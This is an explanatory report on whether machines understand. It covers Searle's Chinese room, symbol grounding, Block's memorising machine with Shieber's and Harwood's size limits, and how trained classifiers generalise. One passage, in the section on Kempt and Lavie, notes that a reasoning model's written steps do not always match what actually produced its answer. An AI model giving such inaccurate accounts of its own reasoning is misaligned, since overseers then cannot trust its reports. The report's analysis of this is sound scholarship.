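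The rain in a simulated storm stays inside the simulation, where, as Rapaport notes, it could wet only a simulated person, whereas numbers, moves and sentences reach the user intact. Understanding is not an output, so it's not obvious which group it belongs to. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chess games meet this condition, unlike rainstorms. Rapaport thinks cognition meets it because cognition is information processing, but Searle thinks it doesn't.

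Searle denied that computers really do even arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that, on the weak-AI view, a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation". The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add and that people add by using them. But nobody disputes that the sum is correct, the game won or the proof valid, and often that is all the user needs.

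In 1985, the philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the choice between simulating intelligence and having it by comparing two kinds of manufactured diamond. A simulated diamond, such as cubic zirconia, is a fake, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a factory. He thought AI researchers wanted synthetic intelligence in this sense. In *On the Verisimilitude of Artificial Intelligence* (2005), González and Vergauwen use the example of Stradivarius violins to argue that a good simulation only needs to resemble its original, so AI can succeed at simulating intelligence without duplicating it.

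The contrast works for diamonds because chemists know that a diamond is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The two sides disagree about what understanding consists of. Searle thinks it is some biological power of the brain, and his opponents think it is the way the parts are organised. Origin could matter too. Daniel Dennett pointed out that a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour is still a fake, whereas vodka is real vodka whoever makes it. Dretske thought mental states were like the wine because they needed the right history of natural selection or learning. A machine that learns could perhaps acquire such a history.

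Cubic zirconia is softer than diamond and conducts heat much less well, so a jeweller can detect it with a probe. Searle's Chinese room example rules out any such test, a further difference that matters to users.

### Why failures do not settle the argument

Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his distinction between simulating understanding and having it gives no reason to expect the room to fail anywhere, even beyond some limit. The two multiplication programs at the start of this report generalise very differently, but Searle would treat them alike, since a person could look up products or follow the steps of long multiplication without knowing what a number is. He explicitly denied that his point was about machines that reach the same output by different methods, and held that no formal method would be enough for understanding.

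A chatbot's failure at an easy puzzle is no evidence that Searle was right, because he would have denied understanding even to a chatbot that never failed, and people make mistakes about things they understand. Good performance can't refute him either. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* says that ChatGPT and similar models have completed the refutation of his argument, and the philosopher Paul Thagard thought that self-driving cars had refuted it. But if the evidence is only that the machines do well, Searle had already assumed a machine that did better. Evidence from inside the models could count for more, because it might show whether they merely match symbols.

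Reliability also doesn't require understanding or follow from it. A pocket calculator is very reliable but, on almost anyone's view, understands nothing. A tired surgeon may understand an operation well and still cut in the wrong place. A hospital that wants to know whether a program will misread its scans therefore has to study the program's errors, and would learn nothing about them from a proof that Searle was right or wrong.

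Failures are relevant for people who define understanding differently. *Verbal parity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson with the reply that the room would understand Chinese if it produced its answers from an internal model of how things in the world are related. SHRDLU had such a model of its blocks. On this definition, a sharp failure on a simple new question is evidence against understanding, because it suggests that the model is missing or wrong.

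The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle about Searle's assumption that a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it. Natural selection works on behaviour, so understanding would then bring no advantage, and it is hard to see why it evolved. Searle could reasonably answer that evolution keeps whatever mechanism works, and in animals this may have been one that understands. Similarly, a metal pump could do the heart's work, but hearts evolved from muscle because muscle was what animals had.

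### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated Searle's point as the symbol grounding problem. If you tried to learn Chinese as your first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, every definition would lead to more symbols you didn't understand. Harnad proposed connecting some basic words to the world through the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it saw.

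This is a version of the robot reply, and Harnad had an answer to Searle's story about the man in the robot's head. He argued that turning light into signals is a physical process, not a computation. If Searle receives only the camera's output, he is not doing everything the system does, so his failure to understand proves little about the system. If he also does the camera's job, he has to see what is in front of it. Searle's method of putting himself in the machine's place therefore works only for pure programs. But by 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad was arguing that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

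The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*. They defined meaning as the relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise B used to send, and A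 reads a meaning into it, much as ELIZA's users did. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it cannot connect the words with bears or sticks.

Bender and Koller, unlike Searle, predict a failure in behaviour, so experiments are relevant to their argument. They put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears. This disproves the simple prediction that language models must fail at such requests, but these models differ from the octopus because they learn from a vast amount of text, including advice on bears, rather than from only two people's chat.

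Many current models learn from more than the form of language. Developers also train them on images and reward them for writing programs that pass tests. Bender and Koller allowed that such data, for example code paired with tests of its results, might contain clues to meaning, so their argument doesn't straightforwardly cover these models.

Another reply is that text already connects a model to the world. Fodor, Dretske and others developed theories of meaning on which an internal state is about bears if it has the right causal connection with bears. A model's use of "bear" goes back to writers who had seen bears. Most people who can talk about kiwis or quarks have no more direct a connection with them. But those people have direct experience of many other things, and the disagreement is now about whether a system needs any direct experience for its words to be about things.

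### What identical behaviour would leave open

Even if a machine behaved exactly as a person would in every situation, it might still matter whether it understood anything. One reason is moral standing, that is, whether people could wrong the machine itself by mistreating it. Searle later described his argument as showing that running a program is not enough for either intentionality or consciousness. But understanding and consciousness may not go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a program might understand language without being conscious, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language. People who object to cruelty to dogs care about what dogs feel, not whether they can follow a story. The Chinese room therefore bears on moral standing mainly if understanding requires consciousness, or if the same argument works for feeling.

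Responsibility is another reason the difference matters. In one variation on the robot reply, a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his notebooks with no idea what is happening. He is not guilty, because he is not the agent. If nothing else in the robot understands what it is doing either, only people can be to blame, such as those who built it or sent it out. If the robot does understand, it might share the blame, though understanding may not be enough. Young children often understand what they are doing, but adults don't hold them fully responsible.

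The difference could also affect whether a machine can vouch for what it says. When a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless, she gives him evidence and also vouches for the claim. A thermometer only gives evidence. A machine that was right as often as the doctor on the same cases would give equally good evidence. But if it understood nothing, it could not be sincere, and the patient would have to hold a person or company responsible for any mistake.

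Rapaport argues that people already overlook this difference when they treat Google's AI summaries like a knowledgeable person's replies. Some critics call the output of language models "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) reports the objection that even a bullshitter has some purpose in speaking.

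### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Searle died in 2025, and philosophers still disagree about whether his argument works. The debate is now about language models rather than Schank's programs, and some current positions would have seemed far-fetched in 1980.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, though they leave consciousness aside. They start from ordinary descriptions of what such a system does, such as "it answered a question about the capital of France." They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing the answer, and that knowing something involves believing it. They reject the objection that the system is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description of how something works doesn't rule out a higher-level one. People can be described as collections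 of cells and still have beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also reject the objection that these systems make up facts and reason badly, since people do both too.

Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on its first step, the claim that the system literally answers questions. Searle would say that it answers them only in the sense in which an automatic door "knows" when to open. Cappelen and Dever reply that a critic needs a reason to treat the description as a metaphor. Their case is stronger for language models than it would be for doors, because a model's answers fit together across a long conversation and respond to objections. But Searle assumed that the room could do this too, so the difference won't persuade anyone who accepts his argument.

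Kempt and Lavie make a more limited claim, about reasoning rather than understanding. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them on worked solutions, then reward them for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add these to get 1,692. The model uses each written step as input for the next ones, so the steps can serve the same purpose for it as for a person working on paper. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can solve a larger class of problems with such steps than without them. They conclude that a simulation of reasoning can be a form of reasoning, as simulated addition can be addition.

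Kempt and Lavie therefore want to drop the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability. A parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. The phrase may also lead the public to underestimate what the models can do, and so the risks of using them. Kempt and Lavie still think that the models' reasoning is brittle because they lack common sense and grounding. Unlike Searle's claim, this one is about why models fail, and experiments could disprove it. One weakness in their case is that the steps a model writes do not always match what determined its answer. When they don't match, the text only simulates reasoning, whatever produced the answer.

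Kempt and Lavie also discuss an objection by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argued in 2024 that people reason from theories about what causes what, while language models only extract patterns from data. On this view, the models cannot strictly deduce anything. That conclusion has not held up well, since models now write long mathematical proofs that a proof checker can verify step by step. The objection is stronger for questions about cause and effect in unfamiliar situations, where there is no checker.

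Others grant language models some of the functions of understanding but not the human kind. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that ChatGPT has internal representations that meet the conditions of several leading theories of mental content. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether it also has the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that a model's kind may rest on statistical patterns too large for any person to hold in mind. This position fits the uneven abilities of current systems better than an all-or-nothing answer does. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood German only partly, but he held that the computer understood nothing. Talk of a separate, machine kind of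 understanding may only relabel good performance, so its defenders need to say what besides correct answers would count as evidence for it.

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues are among the strongest critics of claims about machine cognition. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they accept that human thought could be a form of computation but deny that anyone could feasibly build a copy of it by machine learning. They imagine an engineer with an ideal learning method and as many samples of human behaviour as she wants, who has to find a program that imitates it somewhat better than chance. They prove that a method that could always do this efficiently could also solve problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. They conclude that existing systems are at best "decoys", which look like human cognition without capturing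 it.

Searle granted that a machine could behave exactly as if it understood, but denied that it would understand, whereas van Rooij and colleagues deny that engineers can produce the behaviour. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out a gap in their proof. The proof covers behaviour with any pattern, but human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. A task that is intractable in general can be manageable in the cases that arise in practice. The proof also concerns imitating the full range of human behaviour, so it does not limit how well a system could perform in a narrower field.

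In 2023, Guest and Andrea Martin made a different criticism, which does not depend on that proof. Researchers often reason that a model that worked like a human mind would behave like one, so a model that behaves like one must work like one. This is invalid as a deduction, just as wet streets do not prove that it has rained. The behaviour can still be good evidence if other explanations are unlikely. One rival explanation for good conversation is that the machine has stored its answers in advance, like Ned Block's imaginary memorising machine, so the strength of the evidence depends on whether anything could store enough answers.

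## Block's memorising machine: how large a perfect pretender must be, 1981 to 2025

Ned Block invented his memorising machine to solve a puzzle about pretending. Someone who feels no pain can groan, lie down and ask for aspirin, and a perfect actor could keep this up indefinitely. Philosophers had long used such actors to argue against behaviourism, the view that having a mental state means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Hilary Putnam had also imagined the reverse case, people so stoical that they are often in pain but never show it.

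Block noticed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that an actor needs only a strong wish to seem in pain to fake it, but that there is no obvious equivalent for intelligence. To give sensible answers to anything that anybody might ask, a system apparently has to be able to find sensible answers, and then it isn't faking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber compares two accusations of pretending in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Someone who says that Peter is only pretending to be ill to get out of school may well be right, but it sounds silly to say that Pietro is only pretending to be fluent in Italian after hearing him speak it perfectly for an hour.

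Block's answer was that a system with no intelligence could pretend perfectly if it had a long enough list.

### The machine

Block began by giving the behaviourist the best definition of intelligence he could. He defined it as the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He didn't want the definition to depend on the verdict of judges, who can be prejudiced against machines or, as ELIZA's users showed, easily fooled. Because it requires only the capacity, it covers questions that nobody happens to ask, and it counts a paralysed person, or a clever one who chooses to act stupid, as intelligent. By "intelligence" Block meant having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than somebody else.

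He then supposed that the test lasts an hour. People can type only a limited number of characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. He imagined a large team with a very large grant writing out every conversation in which one party's side is sensible. To keep the personality consistent, the team might write what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

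The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on until the hour is up. In a tidier version, the list becomes a branching tree that stores one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point. Both versions work like the multiplication table, with conversations in place of sums. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956. They wrote that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses to all possible inputs would satisfy what they called Turing's definition of thinking, but would not match the usual idea of thinking.

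Block concluded that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. He compared the machine to Jones, a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop admiring Jones's chess when we learned his method, though his moves would be just as good.

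Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because of how they produced the behaviour. He called this doctrine psychologism. It doesn't require intelligent beings to work as we do. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who wrote good books and traded with us because their minds worked differently. He required only some minimum "richness" in the processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly what this richness was. He thought he didn't need to, just as nobody needs a better definition of life to reject one that implies paper clips are alive.

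Searle meant his argument to cover every program, but Block attacked only a very crude one and could allow that a computer with a better program might think.

### Was the machine really unintelligent?

An obvious objection is that the machine works only for an hour. Block replied that people have a time limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His critic might say that people could go on for ever if they never died and had unlimited memory, but that appeals to the mechanisms inside people, which a behaviourist isn't supposed to do. Block's reply is a good defence against a behaviourist definition of intelligence, but it is less useful to somebody who relies on the machine and needs to know what happens when it runs past its one-hour limit.

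The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. But it is hard to find behaviour that shows this. The machine can't discuss this morning's news, but Block had already pointed out that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for twenty-five years. If the judge teaches Crusoe a new word and asks him to use it, the list contains that conversation too. By design, nothing the machine says within the hour reveals its lack of intelligence. Ben-Yami's view is more convincing if "behaviour" includes what the machine would do after its entries run out.

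The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, defended the machine's intelligence. He supposes that somebody has written an intelligent program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. The program runs in a loop, in which it reads a message, uses its knowledge to react, and updates that knowledge. Software that optimises programs often "unrolls" a loop by writing out several rounds in full, which can make the program faster. McDermott imagines an optimiser that unrolls Bertha's loop completely. It works out and stores in advance the reply to every possible first message, then to every possible second message, and so on for an hour of conversation.

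At the start the program contains a record that Bertha's husband is called Herb. By the end the record is gone, and "Herb" appears only as the stored reply in a vast number of places where the judge might ask for his name. The program is now in effect Block's table. Every step preserved its behaviour, and McDermott can find no step at which it stopped being intelligent. He thinks people call the table stupid because they picture a clerk looking things up, when they should consider the table as a whole.

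This argument has two weak points. First, the lack of a definite step doesn't show that nothing changed. A man who loses his hairs one at a time goes bald, although no single hair makes the difference. Second, to work out Bertha's reply to every possible message, the optimiser must do something very like running the model through every possible conversation. In that case the thinking took place while the table was being made. McDermott disqualifies a table that actors produced by acting out all the conversations, because the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. He calls his own procedure "perfectly mindless", but it seems open to the same complaint. His argument still shows that Block's verdict is less obvious than the remark about the toaster suggests.

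### How large the table would be

Block used an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The tree version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. Only the judge's fifty turns then add to the number of branches, which is still 10^750.

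McDermott's estimate is larger because he allows longer messages, up to 500 characters and mostly in common words. He finds about 10^367 possible messages per turn, which over fifty turns comes to 10^18,350. (He prints 10^17,500, a slip that hardly matters at this scale.) The table must also store the timing of each reply, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a machine that answered both equally fast would give itself away.

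Such numbers did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and Copeland accepts that a merely possible machine is enough for that. Block also suggested ways to make the machine less far-fetched. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons might write the tapes. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words. Real people get bored and misread questions, so a smaller set of trees, with some of ELIZA's tricks added, might match their performance. But he conceded that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table much without solving the hard problems of AI, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a topic.

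Daniel Dennett proposed a revised definition of intelligence in 1978, after hearing an early version of Block's paper. He defined it as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids exponential explosion. The resources Block's table needs grow exponentially because each extra turn multiplies them rather than adding a fixed amount.

Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the process inside. He also saw a dilemma in the word "avoids". If an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since for all we know our brains only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is enough, some version of his machine might qualify. Finally, he called the condition ad hoc, an exception Dennett had made for one awkward case. Shieber disagrees that it is ad hoc, because ruling out exponential storage means requiring that the system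 has not memorised its answers, and memorising them is what made the machine seem unintelligent.

Block's logical point therefore stands. The more practical question for Turing's interrogator is whether a conversation can reveal that the other party is a lookup table.

### Dennett's quick probe and Shieber's bound

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett attributed to Turing the assumption that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption. We make a similar assumption about people when we let them drive for decades after passing a test that lasts less than an hour. Block's machine shows that the quick-probe assumption could be false. Shieber set out to calculate how likely it is to mislead us in the actual universe.

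He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels, shows Peter the result and asks which network it came from. With enough computing power, Peter can always tell if the networks are different, but he can only guess if they are the same. His chance of guessing right *k* times in a row is 1 in 2^*k*, which is less than one in a thousand after ten rounds. Victoria can therefore make her remaining doubt as small as she likes by adding rounds, although she never has a proof in the ordinary sense.

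Shieber treats the Turing test in the same way. Say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least 50 per cent of all possible sequences of remarks, including those nobody ever tries. The judge draws *k* sequences at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than 75 per cent of them. A system that lacks the capacity could still pass by luck, which would be a false positive.

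Such a system fails on more than half of all sequences, so on average it would fail on at least *k*/2 in the sample. To pass, it must fail on fewer than *k*/4, half that number. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a random count with average μ falls below that average by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−μδ²/2). With μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2, this becomes e^(−*k*/16).

| Random conversations (*k*) | Chance of a false positive is at most |
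| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 1 in 140 million |
| 369 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 |

Shieber puts the chance of a false positive after 300 conversations at 1 in 10^10 and adds that a test of all humanity would be expected to produce none. His formula actually gives about 1 in 1.4 × 10^8, which would allow around fifty. The mistake does not harm his argument, because the formula overstates the chance, and a tighter version of the Chernoff bound puts it below 1 in 10^17. The opposite error, failing a system that has the capacity, also becomes rapidly less likely as *k* grows, provided the system would respond sensibly to clearly more than 75 per cent of all sequences, as Shieber assumes people would.

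### Less than a minute of talk

The judge now has good evidence that the system could handle at least half of all possible conversations. If the system is a table, it must have entries for at least half of them. That is hardly easier than covering them all, because the number of possible conversations doubles with every bit of information in the judge's remarks, so halving the table saves only one bit, or about one typed character.

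Shieber then estimates how many bits the universe could hold. On his first estimate, the smallest region that could store one bit is about 10^−35 metres across, which allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect us is no larger than 10^79 cubic metres. That gives 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200 to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 670 (664, more exactly), so once the judge's remarks contain that many bits of information, there are more possible conversations than the universe could record.

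Readers can largely predict each letter of English from those before it, so English carries about one bit per character, or about five bits per word. The critical length is therefore around 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say at a normal speed.

This result depends little on the physical assumptions. If the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much as Shieber supposed, the judge would need about 800 words, or four minutes. The holographic principle, a result from the study of gravity and quantum theory, lowers the storage limit to about 10^120 bits, so the judge would need about 80 words. According to Shieber, this limit holds however finely matter divides, so Block's electron-sized scribes could not help. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for the time signals need to cross such an enormous memory. He reports in a blog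 post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that no memorising machine could pass a test of more than a few seconds.

Shieber claims only that Block's machine gives us no reason to doubt that whatever passes the test is intelligent, unless we worry about machines that could not exist.

### The conversations that judges actually have

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge draws conversations uniformly, so that every possible sequence of remarks is equally likely, but real judges favour some conversations over others. Many say hello, then ask where the other party comes from and what it does for fun. Suppose that nine in ten of their conversations follow a few thousand common paths. A table that covers only those paths will pass nine tests in ten, although it covers a tiny fraction of all possible conversations. More tests by the same judges will not change this,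 because the factor e^(−*k*/16) applies only if the sample comes from the space that the conclusion is about.

Shieber points out that judges can also do better than chance, since they can base each new question on earlier answers. This depends on the judges wanting to do so. According to McDermott, the organisers of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on Turing's game, asked judges not to probe too sharply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a decade of transcripts showed that "not-very-subtle" questions could easily expose the programs.

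A related trick is what Shieber calls the "cooked demo". A presenter who knows which topics a program handles well can keep to them and produce an impressive transcript. The transcript proves nothing to readers, because they can't tell whether the questions were free. They can be sure only by asking their own. The tests must also be separate. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, the method Jones uses at chess. Each judge finds the conversation perfectly human because the replies come from the other judge.

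### Where a table would be enough

In a narrow enough setting, Shieber's reasoning about size shows that a table is feasible. Suppose a booking service accepts only 1,000 different messages at each turn, and every conversation ends after three turns. A table then needs 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or 10^9, to have a reply ready for every full conversation. At 100 characters per reply, the table takes up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Perfect performance over three turns is therefore no evidence against a table. But the service's owner doesn't need such evidence, because the table covers everything a customer can do.

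With ten turns, the table needs 10^30 entries. At the same 100 characters each, they would fill 10^20 one-terabyte drives, more than ten billion for every person alive. If the service replies well to conversations drawn at random from this set, the owner knows without looking inside that it is not using a table.

The numbers grow like this only if the right reply can depend on everything that came before. If it depends only on the last message, 1,000 entries are enough for a conversation of any length. This suggests a way to catch a memoriser. McDermott imagines a judge who says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program stores the name in one place and retrieves it when asked. A pure table needs a separate copy of the whole later conversation for every name the judge might have given. A few such facts, mentioned early and needed late, would require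 a larger table than could exist.

Even in the ten-turn service, though, most customers may want one of a few common things. A table of the million most common conversations might then satisfy nearly all of them and fail the rest. Whether this is good enough depends on how serious the failures are. A customer who can't book a window seat will phone instead, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable if the rare messages were about chest pain.

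### Too small to be a table

A tester who knows how large a program is can sometimes rule out a lookup table without assuming anything about the universe. Alfred Harwood worked out how in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a 2025 LessWrong post. A table has to grow with every input it answers correctly, while a program that calculates its answers stays the same length however many inputs the tester tries.

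Harwood finds the smallest possible table by giving the shortest codes to the most common entries. If a table has *m* cells and a string fills *n* of them, its code takes log2(*m*/*n*) bits. When all the strings are different, the whole table takes at least *m* × log2 *m* bits. His example is a program of a million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of whatever it receives. A million bits could hold at most about 63,000 cells, or 31,500 inputs with their outputs, so if the program answers more inputs than that correctly, it is not a table.

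The program may still not be doing what the tester thinks. For instance, it could add the zeros only to inputs below a certain length. Harwood says that his result rules out a table but doesn't show that the program computes the intended function. Programs can also combine calculation and lookup in many ways. One might calculate the last digit of a number, then look up the square of that digit. One reader commented that nearly all real programs mix the two methods, and that the choice of algorithm usually matters more than whether the program uses a table.

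Harwood's approach shows that LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in the San Diego test, is not Block's machine. The model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each. If, as Block guessed, 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense, the model has no room for even one bit per opening remark. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) calls such models glorified lookup tables in a looser sense, meaning that they succeed at a task only if their training data contained "sufficiently similar tasks". Block's machine cannot use similarity, so it needs a different entry if the judge changes even one letter.

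### Compact machines that might still be pretending

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws two lessons from the size of the table. One is that anyone who says no computer could ever pass the Turing test has to argue about resources. Human conversations are finite, so a table could in principle contain them all, and a computer using it could pass. A sceptic could still claim, for example, that every program that passes must, like the table, grow exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this claim in 2011, and LLaMa's success now counts against it, at least for five-minute tests with ordinary judges.

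The other lesson is a reply to Searle. A lookup table large enough to give good answers could not exist, so a real program would have to get them in some other way, presumably by representing concepts, learning and reasoning, which we would expect to find in a mind. When people imagine Searle's man matching symbols in a room, they may be picturing something as simple as a lookup table, and it's easy to agree that a lookup table understands nothing.

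Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to take a position on "such a weighty matter". The reply implies that a compact program would have a mind because it was compact, while a huge program with exactly the same behaviour would not. His caution seems right, because the reply moves quickly from how a program must be organised to what it understands. But it does explain why a compact program should cope with conversations its makers never thought of.

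Block had already described some compact machines that he thought were arguably unintelligent. One uses the positions and speeds of all the elementary particles in your body at one moment to compute their paths, and so predicts which keys your fingers would press. Another does the same with your neurons, and a third with the psychological mechanisms that some future science might describe. These machines solve the same equations repeatedly instead of storing answers, so a year-long conversation needs the same equipment as an hour-long one. Dennett's condition about exponential explosion therefore doesn't exclude them.

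To make the third machine seem unintelligent, Block replaced its computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a manual of your psychology, much like Searle inside the robot's head. The example is open to the same replies as Searle's. Block hedged the claim when he first made it, and according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that it went too far.

The memorising machine fails at the first remark its programmers left out, whereas one of these simulators, if it accurately captured your neurons, would go wrong only where you would. That difference matters to anyone who relies on such a machine.

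## Trained classifiers and game players that succeed for the wrong reasons, 2012 to 2025

McCarthy could predict how MYCIN would fail because people had written its rules and he could read them. Predicting failures this way became rare after 2012, when a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin, and researchers turned to programs that learn from examples. A network of this kind contains millions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them little by little until the network's answers match the labels that people gave the examples. This produces a rule that no person wrote and that is hard to read.

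### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a program learns from three examples: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. Squaring the number fits them all. So does squaring it and adding (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), because the extra term is zero for all three. For 4, the first rule gives 16 and the second gives 22. A fourth example would rule out one of them, but there is always another term that is zero for every example so far. A program's output on new inputs therefore depends partly on something besides the examples, such as whether the training method favors simple rules.

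Developers usually hold back some examples from training and test the finished system on them. These examples come from the same source as the rest, so they follow the training distribution, meaning the kinds of cases the system learned from and how often each kind occurs. A high score is good evidence that the system will do well on further cases from that distribution, which engineers call "in distribution" cases.

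For a different mix there is a simple guarantee, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as the first result to relate one classifier's performance in two settings. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) sets out, it depends on the old error rate, the distance between the two mixes and any difference in the correct answers. If the correct answers stay the same, then

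error rate on the new mix ≤ error rate on the old mix + total variation distance.

The total variation distance between two mixes of cases is the largest amount by which any group's share of the cases differs between them. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The guarantee follows because the cases that the classifier gets wrong are one such group, so their share cannot grow by more than this distance.

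Suppose 10 per cent of the scans at one hospital are of children, compared with 40 per cent at another, and the scans are otherwise alike. The distance between the two sets of scans is 0.3, so a classifier that is wrong on 10 per cent of scans at the first hospital is wrong on at most 40 per cent at the second. Its error rate at the second hospital is 40 per cent if it fails on every child and no adult, and 10 per cent if it fails equally often on children and adults. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows any pattern of errors, including ones that a given kind of classifier could never produce.

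If the mixes do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound allows the classifier to be wrong every time. Passing tests on numbers up to 100 does not guarantee a correct answer to 101 × 7. We know the long-multiplication program gets it right from its method, not from its score. With images, the overlap can easily vanish. A new camera that slightly tints every picture may produce no image that the old one could have produced, even if a person would hardly notice the change.

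### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on examples held back from training. They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and the early data can be used to estimate only this difference. The difference is 0.1 if β is 0.2 and *D* is 10, or if β is 0.6 and *D* is 2. The two forecasts agree at first, but at the peak about 15 per cent of the population is infected at once in the first and about 1.5 per cent in the second.

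D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the model's starting values. On ordinary test photographs they all scored about 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the ordinary scores were no use in predicting which copies would do better. Two copies typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, but on 51 per cent of a set of photographs showing everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

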